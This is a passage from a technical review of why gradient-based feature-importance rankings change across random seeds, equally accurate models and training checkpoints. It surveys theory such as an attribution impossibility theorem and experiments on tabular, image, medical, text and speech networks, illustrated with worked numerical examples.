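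This is good evidence against the simplest account, in which the initial gradient survives as a layer of noise. The difference in size is the stronger evidence. If a trained gradient were the whole initial gradient plus an unrelated learned part, and were ten times larger than the initial gradient, the correlation between the two would be only about 0.1, which is hard to see in a scatter plot. But the initial gradient would then contribute only about 1% of the trained gradient's squared size, too little to explain much of the ranking.

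The result is harder to apply to small datasets. Shah and colleagues used tens of thousands of images, and two of their four benchmarks used convolutional networks. They also trained with a weight decay of 0.0005, an initial step size of 0.1 and momentum, which makes the effective step about ten times larger. On 50,000 images in batches of 256, those settings alone would shrink a weight that gets no gradient from the loss to about 14% of its initial value in 20 epochs and 3% in 40. In a network trained briefly on a few dozen samples without weight decay, such a weight would keep its initial value.

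The seed can also still matter when the correlation with the initial gradient is low. Suppose again that there are two identical features, but each now has two weights in sequence, so that f = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂. The derivative for each feature is then the product of its weights, uv. If a run starts with (u, v) = (0.2, 0.1) for the first feature and (0.4, −0.2) for the second, the initial derivatives are 0.02 and −0.08, so the second feature ranks first by magnitude.

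During training with small steps, the sum u + v grows and the difference u − v shrinks, at the same relative rate for both features. The first feature starts with the larger sum, 0.3 against 0.2, so it ends with the larger derivative, about 0.69 against 0.31, and ranks first. The initial gradient ranks the second feature first, but the starting weights fully determine the final ranking, and swapping them between the two features would reverse it.

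Shah and colleagues compared gradients before and after training, so their comparison does not measure how much the final gradients differ between networks trained from two seeds. In a nonlinear network, the seed can affect the final gradient mainly by determining which of many solutions training reaches, even if no trace of the initial gradient remains.

### Different functions that fit the same data

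A deep network's loss has many minima of about equal depth. Some differ only in the order of their hidden units. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function, so the input gradients stay the same. Rankings differ only when the minima correspond to different functions that agree on the data.

Two functions can agree on every possible input and still have gradients that rank the features differently. Let b be a count, such as the number of rooms in a house, and compare f = 2a + b with g = 2a + b + 0.5 sin(2πb). The sine is zero at every whole number, so f and g give the same output for every possible house. The derivative with respect to a is 2 for both functions. At whole numbers, the derivative with respect to b is 1 for f and 1 + π, or about 4.14, for g, so a ranks first under f and b ranks first under g.

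In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas calls this gradient multiplicity, meaning that two models can agree on infinitely many predictions and still have very different gradients. A reader commenting on the essay instead emphasizes models that agree on nearly all inputs of interest and differ only on unrealistic ones. Geometry supports this emphasis, because if two smooth functions agree on a surface that contains the data, their derivatives along that surface also agree, and only the derivatives across it can differ.

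With two identical features, the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. Along this line, the output changes at the rate w₁ + w₂, which is 1 in both runs. Saliency measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes and the other stays fixed, which moves the input off the line. Each feature's score therefore depends on both the sum w₁ + w₂, which the data determine, and the difference w₁ − w₂, which they do not.

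### The same labels with almost arbitrary gradients

Black and colleagues prove that a classifier's labels barely constrain its gradients. Their result applies to any classifier that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a score, and to any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function g, even one unrelated to the task. There is always a second classifier that assigns the same label to every input but has the gradient of g everywhere outside an arbitrarily narrow strip around the decision boundary.

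The construction adds a constant to g in the regions with a positive label, so that it is positive throughout them, and subtracts a constant in the regions with a negative label. These shifts don't change the gradient of g. Inside the strip, the construction multiplies the shifted function by a factor that falls to zero at the boundary, so the pieces join without a jump.

Suppose two features, a and b, lie between 0 and 1, and the original score is a − 0.5, so the label depends only on a. Let the new score be b + 0.1 where a is above 0.5 and b − 1.1 where a is below it. The new score always has the right sign. Outside a narrow strip around a = 0.5, its gradient is (0, 1), so saliency ranks b first and assigns zero importance to a, even though a fully determines the label.

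The two classifiers assign the same labels but different probabilities. At a = 0.9, the original classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.60 for any b, while the new one gives 0.52 at b = 0 and 0.75 at b = 1. Black and colleagues remark that models with identical predictions are likely to have similar losses, but the theorem does not guarantee this. It also does not show that training would find such a function.

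If two networks give the same probabilities throughout a neighbourhood of an input, their loss gradients there are equal. Nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee similar gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret add a sine wave of height ε and frequency m to the loss, which changes the loss by at most ε but its slope by up to mε. They also point out that a little noise from training can dominate the small loss gradient of a confident prediction.

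### The same loss gradients with different logit gradients

Two networks can have different logit gradients even when all their probabilities match. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes each logit gradient by ∇g but leaves the probabilities and the loss gradient unchanged. The added ∇g cancels in the loss gradient because each class's logit gradient is weighted by the error p_c − t_c, and these errors sum to zero over the classes.

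*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an image network trained on ImageNet. A change of this kind to the network badly distorted the Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits but left those computed from the probabilities unchanged.

Ordinary training, without such deliberate tampering, also leaves a random component in the logits. The update to each class's last-layer weights is proportional to the same error, so the updates also add up to zero over the classes. Without weight decay, plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the last-layer weight vectors. The average logit remains a random combination of the last hidden layer's outputs, with coefficients that depend only on the seed. Its gradient is part of every class's logit gradient but has no effect on any prediction. The size of that part in practice depends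 on the network, and subtracting the average logit before differentiating removes it.

### The impossibility theorem

Since equally good models can rank features differently, an analyst might hope for a better scoring method that gives one correct ranking for all of them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that none exists under certain conditions. They give every feature in every model a non-negative importance score, which could be its average saliency, and ask three things of a ranking:

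- It is *faithful* to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's score for j is higher.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is *complete* if it decides the order of every pair.

The one substantive premise, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, is that for any two features j and k in a collinear group, one model scores j above k and another scores k above j. The models with weights (0.70, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.70) are such a pair.

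A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say j. A stable ranking then puts j first for both models. But the second model scores k higher, so a faithful ranking must put k first for that model. Therefore, no ranking can meet all three requirements.

Caraker and colleagues summarise the result as "pick two", but their definition of faithful is too strong for that summary. Under their definition, a ranking must put j first for one model and k first for the other, so no fixed ranking could be faithful to both, even if it were allowed to leave pairs undecided. The summary is correct under a weaker definition, which only requires that a ranking not contradict the model. The same proof still holds, and a fixed ranking can be faithful to both models by declaring the two features tied. Their averaging method, DASH, does this, giving up completeness.

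The argument is simple, so its strength depends almost entirely on the Rashomon property, which Caraker and colleagues derive from symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, swapping them inside a model gives an equally good model with their scores reversed. If the training algorithm also treats the features alike and exact ties never occur, each order has a probability of one half. Caraker and colleagues describe their argument that ties never occur as informal.

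Correlation alone does not provide that symmetry. In the linear model with r = 0.99 and best weights of (0.6, 0.4), every run that trains for long enough ranks the first feature higher, so the premise fails. Caraker and colleagues found the same dependence on symmetry in experiments with XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another. In a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and changed order in 48% of comparisons between seeds. Another pair of features, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2%. When they switched off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 seeds gave the same ranking.

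The theorem applies unchanged to saliency because its proof does not depend on trees or SHAP. The numerical results in the same work are narrower. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the scores of two features with correlation ρ, but only for boosted trees, and they assume that a feature's score is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. The formula is rough even for trees. At ρ = 0.95 it predicts a ratio of about 10, while trees with a single split gave 2.16.

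For neural networks, Caraker and colleagues claim only that the theorem applies if training makes one feature dominant in each group and the seed can change which one. They tested this on the breast cancer data with 20 small networks and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling. Retraining changed the order of 87% of feature pairs more than a tenth of the time. Repeating the SHAP estimate on one fixed network did so for only 11% of pairs, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the networks. The experiment supports the premise for neural networks in general, but it does not measure how often input gradients change order.

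## What experiments found across random seeds

Since about 2020, researchers have compared input gradients across random seeds by training one architecture several times on the same data and computing the gradients at the same inputs. Their results range from almost no agreement to nearly complete agreement. Caraker and colleagues showed that retraining a neural network can also reorder its SHAP values, but they did not test input gradients.

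### Tabular data

In 2021, Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets, changing only the seed. They drew 24 networks at random and compared their gradients in pairs at every test input. Two of the datasets cover credit customers in Germany and Taiwan. The other three are used to predict income from census data (Adult), choose the dose of a blood thinner (Warfarin), and detect epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity (Seizure).

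| Dataset | Top-5 overlap between seeds | Top-5 overlap between inputs, same network | Spearman correlation between seeds | Test inputs whose predicted class varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 8.7% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 8.2% |
| Warfarin | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 9.8% |
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 57% |
| Seizure | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 6.0% |

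On Adult, two networks trained from different seeds shared about four of the top five features for the same person. On German Credit, they shared 1.35 of five on average, hardly more than the 1.0 that two different customers shared within one network. For some features of German Credit customers, the sign of the gradient also differed between networks, so the same fact counted for a prediction in one network and against it in another.

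After correction for the same-network baseline, as with the Taiwanese data earlier, the overlap is 0.69 for Adult, 0.48 for Warfarin, 0.47 for Taiwanese Credit, 0.09 for German Credit and just below zero for Seizure. Warfarin and Taiwanese Credit are nearly equal on this measure, although their raw overlaps differ by 0.09. Even on the datasets with higher agreement, a fair part of it comes from features that rank high for nearly everyone.

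### Dataset size and correlated features

Black and colleagues describe German Credit as an outlier because it has only 800 rows. For more than half of the customers in its test set, at least two of the 24 networks made different predictions. The networks have similar accuracy but compute different functions, so their gradients are unlikely to match.

On the Seizure data, the networks classify about 97.5% of the recordings correctly and their predictions seldom differ, yet agreement on the top five features is even lower. This makes a shortage of data a less convincing explanation. Each input is one second of brain activity, stored as 178 successive voltage readings, and neighbouring readings are strongly correlated. A network can shift weight from one reading to the next with almost no loss of accuracy, as in the example with two nearly identical features. This explanation is plausible but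 untested, since Black and colleagues did not vary the correlation.

The same study also covered two image datasets, with 200 networks each. The top-5 overlap between seeds was 0.26 on Fashion-MNIST, which has tens of thousands of small pictures of clothes, and 0.63 on a much smaller collection of colon tissue images. Comparing datasets is a poor way to isolate the effect of size, because so much else differs between them.

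A better test changes the amount of data but keeps the task the same. Explanations tend to become more stable as the training data grow, according to the summary of Poiret and colleagues' 2023 study in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026). With only 13 coral samples to train on, Victor's networks gave lists with a Nogueira index of 0.00 to 0.06 between seeds.

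More data helps stabilize rankings, but a large dataset with many interchangeable features can still give unstable ones. High accuracy doesn't indicate that rankings are stable, and the results for the Seizure networks show that consistent predictions are only weak evidence of stability.

### Photographs

In 2023, Woerl and colleagues trained 30 image networks for each of three architectures, VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101, which are named for their number of layers. They used photographs from CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and Imagenette, which has ten ImageNet classes at 128 by 128 pixels. The 30 ResNet18 networks for Imagenette had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%.

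The signal-to-noise ratio of the input gradients was between 0.44 and 0.59 in all six combinations, so the part that varied between networks was roughly twice the size of the part they shared. If the variation is unrelated from one network to the next, a ratio of s gives two networks' gradients a typical cosine similarity of about s²/(1 + s²), which is 0.16 at the lower end of the range and 0.26 at the upper end. In one photograph of a golf ball, which Woerl and colleagues picked by hand as a bad case, the area one network highlighted barely overlapped with the average map.

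The ratio differed between classes but did not correlate with how well the networks predicted an image, so a confident prediction does not indicate a stable map.

These figures may overstate the disagreement that matters, because Woerl and colleagues differentiated logits, so their gradients include the random component that all classes share. That component is unlikely to be most of the noise, given how far the highlighted regions moved.

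Woerl and colleagues ran the same test on other attribution methods, using SmoothGrad on top of Integrated Gradients:

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio, lowest and highest of six |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.25–0.42 |
| Input gradient | 0.44–0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45–0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.47–0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58–0.74 |
| LIME | 0.61–1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.61–1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.82–3.17 |

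Only Grad-CAM had ratios above 1, and not in every network. Its advantage is real but slightly smaller than these ratios suggest, because standard Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero, which raises the ratio for normal noise from zero to about 0.7. The ratio of 0.82 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 is barely above that level, while the 3.17 for ResNet101 on Imagenette is far above it. Grad-CAM maps are also much coarser than pixel maps, so they have less detail that can vary across seeds.

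SHAP ranked last despite its strong theoretical basis. This may be partly because it estimates its values from random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that these values can therefore vary even when the network and the input stay the same. Woerl and colleagues also suggest that a method that picks out exactly the features a network uses will show more of the differences between networks. If so, scores that vary across seeds can still accurately reflect the features each network uses.

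### Width, depth and nonlinearity

Woerl and colleagues built small networks for Fashion-MNIST to find out which parts of an architecture cause the noise. The simplest had one convolutional layer followed by a linear classifier. They added layers, up to four, and varied the number of filters from 4 to 128. They tested networks with and without ReLU units and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch). They trained 20 networks for every combination.

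Gradients varied less across seeds in wider networks. The ratio of the gradient's shared part to its random part rose roughly with the square root of the width, so four times as many filters would roughly double it. Averaging would produce this growth if every filter added the same shared part and an independent random part, because w filters multiply the shared part by w but the typical size of the random part by only √w.

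Greater depth lowered the ratio, and nonlinearity lowered it most. Shallow networks with neither ReLU nor max-pooling gave by far the best results. A linear softmax classifier has a convex loss, with a single valley, so every run moves toward the same solution. Some noise remained, probably because training stopped before the weights had settled, as with two features that have a correlation of 0.99. Deeper networks without ReLU also compute a linear function of the pixels, but their loss is not convex in the weights, and their gradients were noisier.

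The large networks fit this pattern only loosely. ResNet101's ratio was 0.44 on both sets of photographs, lower than ResNet18's 0.56 and 0.59. But VGG19, with 19 layers, matched the 101-layer network on CIFAR-10 and the 18-layer one on Imagenette, so depth can't be the whole explanation. The type of normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, hardly mattered. The ratio was 0.694 with statistics from the whole batch and 0.702 with statistics from each image alone.

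### Initial weights and batch order

To separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the batch order, Woerl and colleagues trained a group of ResNet18 networks from identical initial weights. The ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, and the highlighted regions still differed between networks.

These two numbers allow a rough split of the noise. Let m be the squared length of the mean gradient over all runs, a the variance due to the initial weights alone and b the rest of the variance. With varying initial weights, the squared ratio is m/(a + b). With fixed initial weights, the effect of that particular starting point becomes part of the mean, so the squared ratio is typically (m + a)/b. Setting these equal to 0.694² and 0.830² gives

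$$\frac{a}{a+b}\approx 0.12$$

The initial weights on their own therefore account for only about an eighth of the variation. Two runs that start from the same weights but see the batches in a different order differ almost as much as two unrelated runs. The estimate is rough, since other groups of ResNet18 networks in the study had ratios from 0.56 to 0.79 under slightly different conditions.

Apicella and colleagues separated the sources of randomness more systematically. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in initial weights, only in batch order, or only in dropout, which switches off random units during training. They used fully connected networks for the tabular tasks, which were recognising spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms, and a 20-layer ResNet for the image tasks, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They produced explanations with plain gradients and three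 other methods, and compared two networks' explanations only where both networks predicted the same class.

On the tabular tasks, varying the initial weights generally gave the lowest top-k agreement. On the image tasks, the three sources of randomness differed less in their effects, which is consistent with the small effect that Woerl and colleagues found in convolutional networks. Traces of the initial weights that remain after training could explain the difference between the tasks, since they affect fully connected layers more than convolutional ones.

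Rankings can also change when the whole seed is fixed. Black and colleagues kept the seed and removed a single example from the training data. On German Credit, the top-5 overlap was then 0.49, so leaving out one of 800 customers replaced about half of the top five features. The overlap was 0.25 on Seizure, 0.57 on Fashion-MNIST and about 0.9 on the other three tabular datasets. A fixed seed lets others reproduce a ranking exactly, but on the unstable datasets almost any change to the data would have produced a different ranking.

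### Medical images

*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks with the same architecture, InceptionV3, trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The maps differed considerably between the two networks for every method tested, including plain gradients, though two networks are too few to show how common such differences are. In a comparison of InceptionV3 with a different architecture, DenseNet121, Grad-CAM gave the most similar maps and the two versions of SmoothGrad the least similar.

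Arun and colleagues also replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and measured how well the maps overlapped with boxes marking the disease. For plain gradients, the overlap did not fall much. This makes agreement between networks harder to interpret, because two networks can produce similar gradient maps by processing the same image in a similar way, whether or not they have learned anything about pneumonia.

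In 2022 Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, a study from Durham University, took a different approach to measurement. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks an explanation came from. If it is right a share M of the time, the consistency of the explanations is

$$C = 1-2\,|M-0.5|$$

Consistency is 1 when the classifier can only guess and 0 when it is always right. The main network was a DenseNet-121 that detected fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays with about 76% accuracy. Its consistency was 0.33 for SHAP and 0.17 for Integrated Gradients. Ordinary neural networks trained on handwritten digits scored between 0 and 0.07 for SHAP. A support vector machine, whose training problem is convex, scored 0.94.

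The low scores show that the networks' maps differ systematically, but not how large the differences are. If one network always gave a corner pixel a score of 0.001 and another always gave it zero, the classifier could separate their maps perfectly and the consistency would be 0, even if the maps were otherwise identical. Random sampling in SHAP can't explain the low scores, because sampling noise makes two networks' maps harder to tell apart and so raises the consistency.

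Watson and colleagues did not test plain gradients, but some of their findings are relevant to them. Changing the seed, the order of the data or the dropout rate lowered consistency by similar amounts. Consistency had no clear link to network size, whereas width and depth did affect the signal-to-noise ratio. Consistency also correlated only weakly with two common quality checks, which measure how well an explanation predicts the network's response to changes in the input and how stable the explanation is under small changes in the input. Passing such checks on one network is therefore little evidence that its explanations would stay similar after retraining.

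### Text and speech

By 2019, Madhyastha and Jain had compared which words in a text were important across seeds. Later tests mostly use transformers, which usually start from a pretrained model. These networks share most of their initial weights, so the seed affects only the initial weights of the new classification layers and the random choices during training. This should make agreement across seeds more likely than in networks trained from scratch.

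Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on four text datasets. For each of the 16 combinations, they trained two networks with different initial weights in the classification layers. They ranked the words and word fragments of each text by the length of the gradient and compared the top quarters of the two rankings. The Jaccard similarity averaged 0.68, which means the top quarters shared about 81% of their entries, far more than the 25% expected by chance.

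But the similarity was 0.69 when Zafar and colleagues compared a trained network with a copy whose classification layers had random, untrained weights. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the two figures were within 0.10 of each other. The copy kept the underlying language model, so the result suggests that the length of the gradient at a word depends more on that model than on what the classification layers learned about the task. SHAP's similarity was 0.65 between seeds but only 0.29 with the untrained copy. The two methods look equally stable across seeds, but much more of SHAP's agreement comes from learning the task.

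Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy partly causes the remaining disagreement. A film review often praises the film in several places, and any one of these passages is enough to classify the review.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT with ten seeds each on meaningless sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. For each network they counted how often the highest-ranked item fell in each position. They then compared these distributions between seeds using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Over six attribution methods, the average distance was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, well above what random choices would produce. The rankings for each network were biased toward different positions, although position carried no information.

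The distances fell to between 0.03 and 0.15 on a real task, detecting statements of cause and effect, where the networks were almost always right. A clear signal in the data seems to make explanations more consistent. But the comparison favors that conclusion, because Kamp and colleagues used only three positions in the real task, one for each sentence in the input. Counting positions over a whole dataset can also hide disagreement, since two networks could choose different sentences in every text and still have identical totals.

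Agreement is lower for speech. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Interspeech 2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues trained wav2vec2, a pretrained speech model, with nine seeds per task, giving 36 pairs of networks each. The tasks were identifying the speaker, the speaker's gender and the intent of a spoken command, and accuracy was at least 99% on all of them. Shen and colleagues compared the top 20% of features, so chance agreement is 0.20. For most combinations of task, method and input format, including plain gradients, agreement was below 0.6. Integrated Gradients did best overall and reached about 0.7 in one case, while LIME was often barely above chance.

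A second of audio contains 16,000 values, and neighbouring values are strongly correlated, as in the Seizure data. Clues to a speaker's identity or gender are spread over the whole recording, so different networks can use different parts and still classify it correctly.

These models are all small by current standards (BERT has 110 million parameters and ModernBERT 149 million), so the results may not carry over to the much larger language models in everyday use.

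### Single features and groups

If correlated features cause much of the instability, ranking groups of them should reduce it. Suppose two thermometers record the same temperature and two sensors record the same humidity. In one run, the thermometers have weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the humidity sensors have weights of 0.6 and 0.1. In another run, the thermometers have weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and the humidity sensors have weights of 0.35 and 0.35. The top feature is a humidity sensor in the first run and a thermometer in the second. But the thermometer weights add up to 1.0 and the humidity weights to 0.7 in both runs, so temperature always ranks above humidity.

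Summing saliency within groups gives a consistent ranking only if interchangeable features are in the same group. If the first thermometer is grouped with the first humidity sensor, and the second thermometer with the second humidity sensor, the group totals are 1.1 and 0.6 in one run and 0.55 and 1.15 in the other, so their ranking reverses.

How a group is scored also matters. Shen and colleagues summed the scores within each 20-millisecond stretch of speech, or averaged them over each word, and neither method improved agreement between seeds. One possible reason is that they kept the signs of the scores. Summing signed gradients over a stretch of audio measures the effect of raising every value in it by the same amount, and speech does not vary that way. This can't be the full explanation, because grouping did not help Integrated Gradients either, and its scores do add up to a meaningful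 total.

When Shen and colleagues instead altered whole words in the audio and measured the effect on the output, agreement across seeds rose sharply only for spoken commands. A command to turn on the lights depends on a few particular words, so the networks can't differ much in which words they use. Every word carries clues to gender and speaker, so even with the audio grouped by word, the networks could rely on different words for those tasks and do equally well.

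The pixels of an image group naturally into regions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method for testing whether an image classifier relies on a sensitive attribute such as gender. OSCAR divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by their average score and takes each block's median rank over the test set. It then correlates these median ranks with those of a network trained to predict the attribute itself, controlling for the ranks from a network trained on balanced data. On photographs of faces, the correlations remained stable when Achara and colleagues retrained all the networks with other seeds.

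The OSCAR paper credits the blocks with smoothing out noise in individual pixels. But the tested version also used Grad-CAM, the most stable method in the photograph experiments, took the median over 1,000 images, and started every network from the same type of pretrained weights. Any of these could account for much of the stability. Raw input gradients averaged over the same blocks might be less stable, particularly if the region a network relies on shifts from one part of an object to another, because averaging over small blocks can't remove that variation.

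*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of single features and groups using plain gradients. Its networks plan delivery routes for 50 customers, choosing one stop at a time. Afifi trained each of six network variants with four seeds and compared the gradients for each choice across all six pairs of seeds. The highest-ranked stop was the same in 50% to 52% of comparisons. Afifi attributes the disagreements to many stops having nearly equal scores.

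Afifi then added up the absolute gradients within four families of features, such as time windows, or capacity and demand. In the variants with a standard attention network, the family with the largest total was the same in 95% to 99% of comparisons. In the variants built on a graph network, it was the same in 81% to 89% of comparisons if the program ruled out forbidden stops in advance, but only about 63% if the network had to learn the rules itself. The networks that had to learn the rules spread their decisions over more kinds of information, which made the top family less certain.

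Grouping raises agreement partly because there are only four families to rank, compared with 50 customers. The 95% to 99% agreement should also be compared with a baseline from the same network. Capacity and demand make up about 60% of the attention network's total gradient, so that family may well rank first at nearly every step of every route. If so, the high agreement would provide little information about individual decisions. The ranking also depends on the method, even when seeds agree. Integrated Gradients ranks time windows first for the same attention network.

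## Why rankings change during training

Most experiments on seeds compare networks after training has finished, but the ranking can also change between checkpoints of a single run, for three unrelated reasons. The network may start using different features. Its weights may keep moving at random around a minimum of the loss. Or the loss gradient may give some examples more weight and others less, even though the network responds to every input as before. The last two can reorder the features even after the network has stopped learning anything new.

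### Coming to use other features

Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, give an example from number theory. They trained a small convolutional network to sort 17,340 elliptic curves, which are defined by cubic equations, into two classes. The input for each curve is a list of 1,229 numbers, one for every prime below 10,000. Each number reflects how many solutions the curve's equation has modulo that prime. After ten epochs, the network classified 99.88% of the held-out curves correctly.

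At several checkpoints, Howard and colleagues averaged the logit gradient for each prime over held-out curves. After epoch 1 these scores looked like noise. By epoch 4 they varied smoothly along the list of primes and had opposite signs for the two classes. By epoch 7 they were concentrated in the small primes and fell towards zero for the large ones. The average inputs of the two classes also differ most at small primes, so the later scores match a known pattern in the data.

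Reweighting by the loss can't explain this shift, because the scores are gradients of the logits. However, the result comes from only one network, and Howard and colleagues rescaled the scores at each checkpoint, so the plots show only their relative sizes.

Later changes are not always improvements. *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Neural Networks in CTR Prediction* describes a network that became more sensitive to every group of features as training went on. At one stage it was memorising information about individual users, and its performance on test data fell. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) examined networks trained on images altered to fool them. The overlap between the features used for different classes was greatest at epoch 110, among the epochs compared, and then faded as the networks began to overfit.

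### Jitter around a minimum

Training usually estimates the loss gradient from a small batch of examples, so every step contains some random error. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient averaged over all training examples is zero, but the error usually isn't, so the weights keep moving.

In a linear model it is easy to work out how far they move. Suppose the loss is half the mean squared error, the target contains noise with variance τ², the batch size is B and the step size is η. Along a direction in which the data have variance v, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηv and adds a random error with variance of about η²τ²v/B. These effects balance when the variance of the weights along that direction is

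$$V=\frac{\eta\,\tau^2}{B\,(2-\eta v)}$$

With step size η = 0.1, τ = 1 and B = 32, the weight of a standardised feature has a standard deviation of about 0.04. If two uncorrelated features have best weights of 0.50 and 0.48, they are in the wrong order at about 36% of checkpoints. Reducing the step size to 0.001 lowers this to less than 0.1%. Features with best weights of 0.50 and 0.20 would almost never be in the wrong order at either step size.

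The variance v nearly cancels out of the formula, so the weights of strongly correlated features fluctuate about as much as those of uncorrelated ones, but far more slowly. At a correlation of 0.99, the difference between the two weights retains about 90% of its deviation after 100 steps. Checkpoints 100 steps apart would therefore give almost the same ranking even if the order reversed many times over a long run, so agreement between neighbouring checkpoints is weak evidence that a ranking has settled.

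Lowering the learning rate during training reduces the jitter, as does averaging checkpoints. If the rate falls quickly, however, the difference between the weights on two correlated features does not have time to converge, and the weights stay close to the values they had when the rate fell. The ranking then stops changing, but it may still be wrong.

In a network that can fit every training example exactly, the jitter from batch sampling dies out because every batch has zero gradient at the minimum. How much this jitter contributes to changes in the saliency of deep networks is unclear, because direct measurements seem to be lacking.

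### Reweighting by the loss gradient

Suppose a two-class classifier has only one logit that varies. The loss gradient at each example is then the logit gradient multiplied by the network's error, or residual. Ninety examples have a logit gradient of (2, 1), so the first feature matters more for them, and ten have a logit gradient of (0, 6), so the second feature matters a great deal for those few.

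Early in training, the residual has a size of 0.5 for every example. The mean absolute scores are

$$s_1=0.9\times0.5\times2+0.1\times0.5\times0=0.90$$

$$s_2=0.9\times0.5\times1+0.1\times0.5\times6=0.75$$

so the first feature ranks higher. Later, the network has become confident about the ninety examples, with residuals of 0.01, but still has residuals of 0.4 on the other ten. The scores are now

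$$s_1=0.9\times0.01\times2+0.1\times0.4\times0=0.018$$

$$s_2=0.9\times0.01\times1+0.1\times0.4\times6=0.249$$

The second feature now ranks first, with almost 14 times the score of the other, although no logit gradient has changed.

The order depends only on the ratio of the residuals, so it would never change if all residuals shrank in the same proportion. If the easy examples have residual e and the hard ones have residual h, the scores are 1.8e and 0.9e + 0.6h, and the first feature ranks higher only while e is more than two thirds of h. The ranking flips early in training, after the features tie when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.70 on the easy examples and 0.55 on the hard ones. The network already classifies all hundred examples correctly at that point, so accuracy stays at 100% through the flip.

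The choice of examples also affects the ranking. A confident mistake on held-out data keeps a residual close to 1 however long training lasts. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of the examples, with an average residual of 0.95 on those and 0.01 on the rest. The mistakes then account for 83% of the total weight. *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2021) treats large loss gradients on test examples as a sign that one part of its network has overfitted. This is a sensible diagnostic, but a feature ranking computed from the same gradients would mostly reflect the mistakes.

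*An Upper Bound on the Critical Volume* instead averages over the training set, where the residuals of memorised examples can shrink almost to zero. The ranking then depends mainly on the examples the network is slowest to fit.

Shrinking residuals can also make a network appear to have stopped using its inputs. *MRI Pulse Sequence Integration for Deep-Learning Based Brain Metastasis Segmentation* (2019) sums the absolute loss gradient over each image and keeps a running total during training to measure how the network learns. This total would level off as the loss fell, even if the network's output responded to the images as strongly as before.

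### What logit gradients avoid and what they lose

A logit gradient does not contain the residual, so every example counts equally at every checkpoint. In the example above, the mean scores are 1.80 and 1.50 both early and late in training, so the first feature still ranks first. In a real network, logits usually grow as predictions become more confident, so the logit gradients grow too. This changes the ranking only if some grow faster than others.

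Removing the residual also removes information about the labels, so logit gradients can't show which features the remaining mistakes depend on. They also give equal weight to equal changes in the logit, even when those changes have very different effects on the predicted probability. Raising a logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 5 to 6 only raises the probability from 0.993 to 0.998.

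In a model with several logits, a component shared by all classes can also change the ranking during training, unless the analyst first subtracts the average logit. Even after that subtraction, the analyst has to choose which class to explain.

A compromise is to divide each example's absolute loss gradient by its sum over the features before averaging. With a single varying logit, the residual cancels exactly. The ninety examples then have scores of (0.67, 0.33) and the other ten have (0, 1), so the averages are 0.60 and 0.40 at both checkpoints. However, an input to which the network hardly responds counts as much as any other, and rounding errors can dominate the score of an input whose loss gradient is almost zero.

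The gain function from *A scalable saliency-based Feature selection method with instance level information* replaces one set of weights with another, so its rankings can still change with the network's confidence.

Comparing rankings helps separate the causes. If the average ranking by loss gradient changes but the ranking by logit gradient does not, reweighting is the likely reason. When only one logit varies, a simpler check is to look at the ranking at a single input. Reweighting can't change that ranking, so any change must have another cause. This check doesn't work with three or more classes, because reweighting can then change the ranking at a single input. Comparing several late checkpoints helps separate jitter from learning, since jitter moves features back and forth in the ranking while learning tends to move them in one direction.

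### Explanation drift

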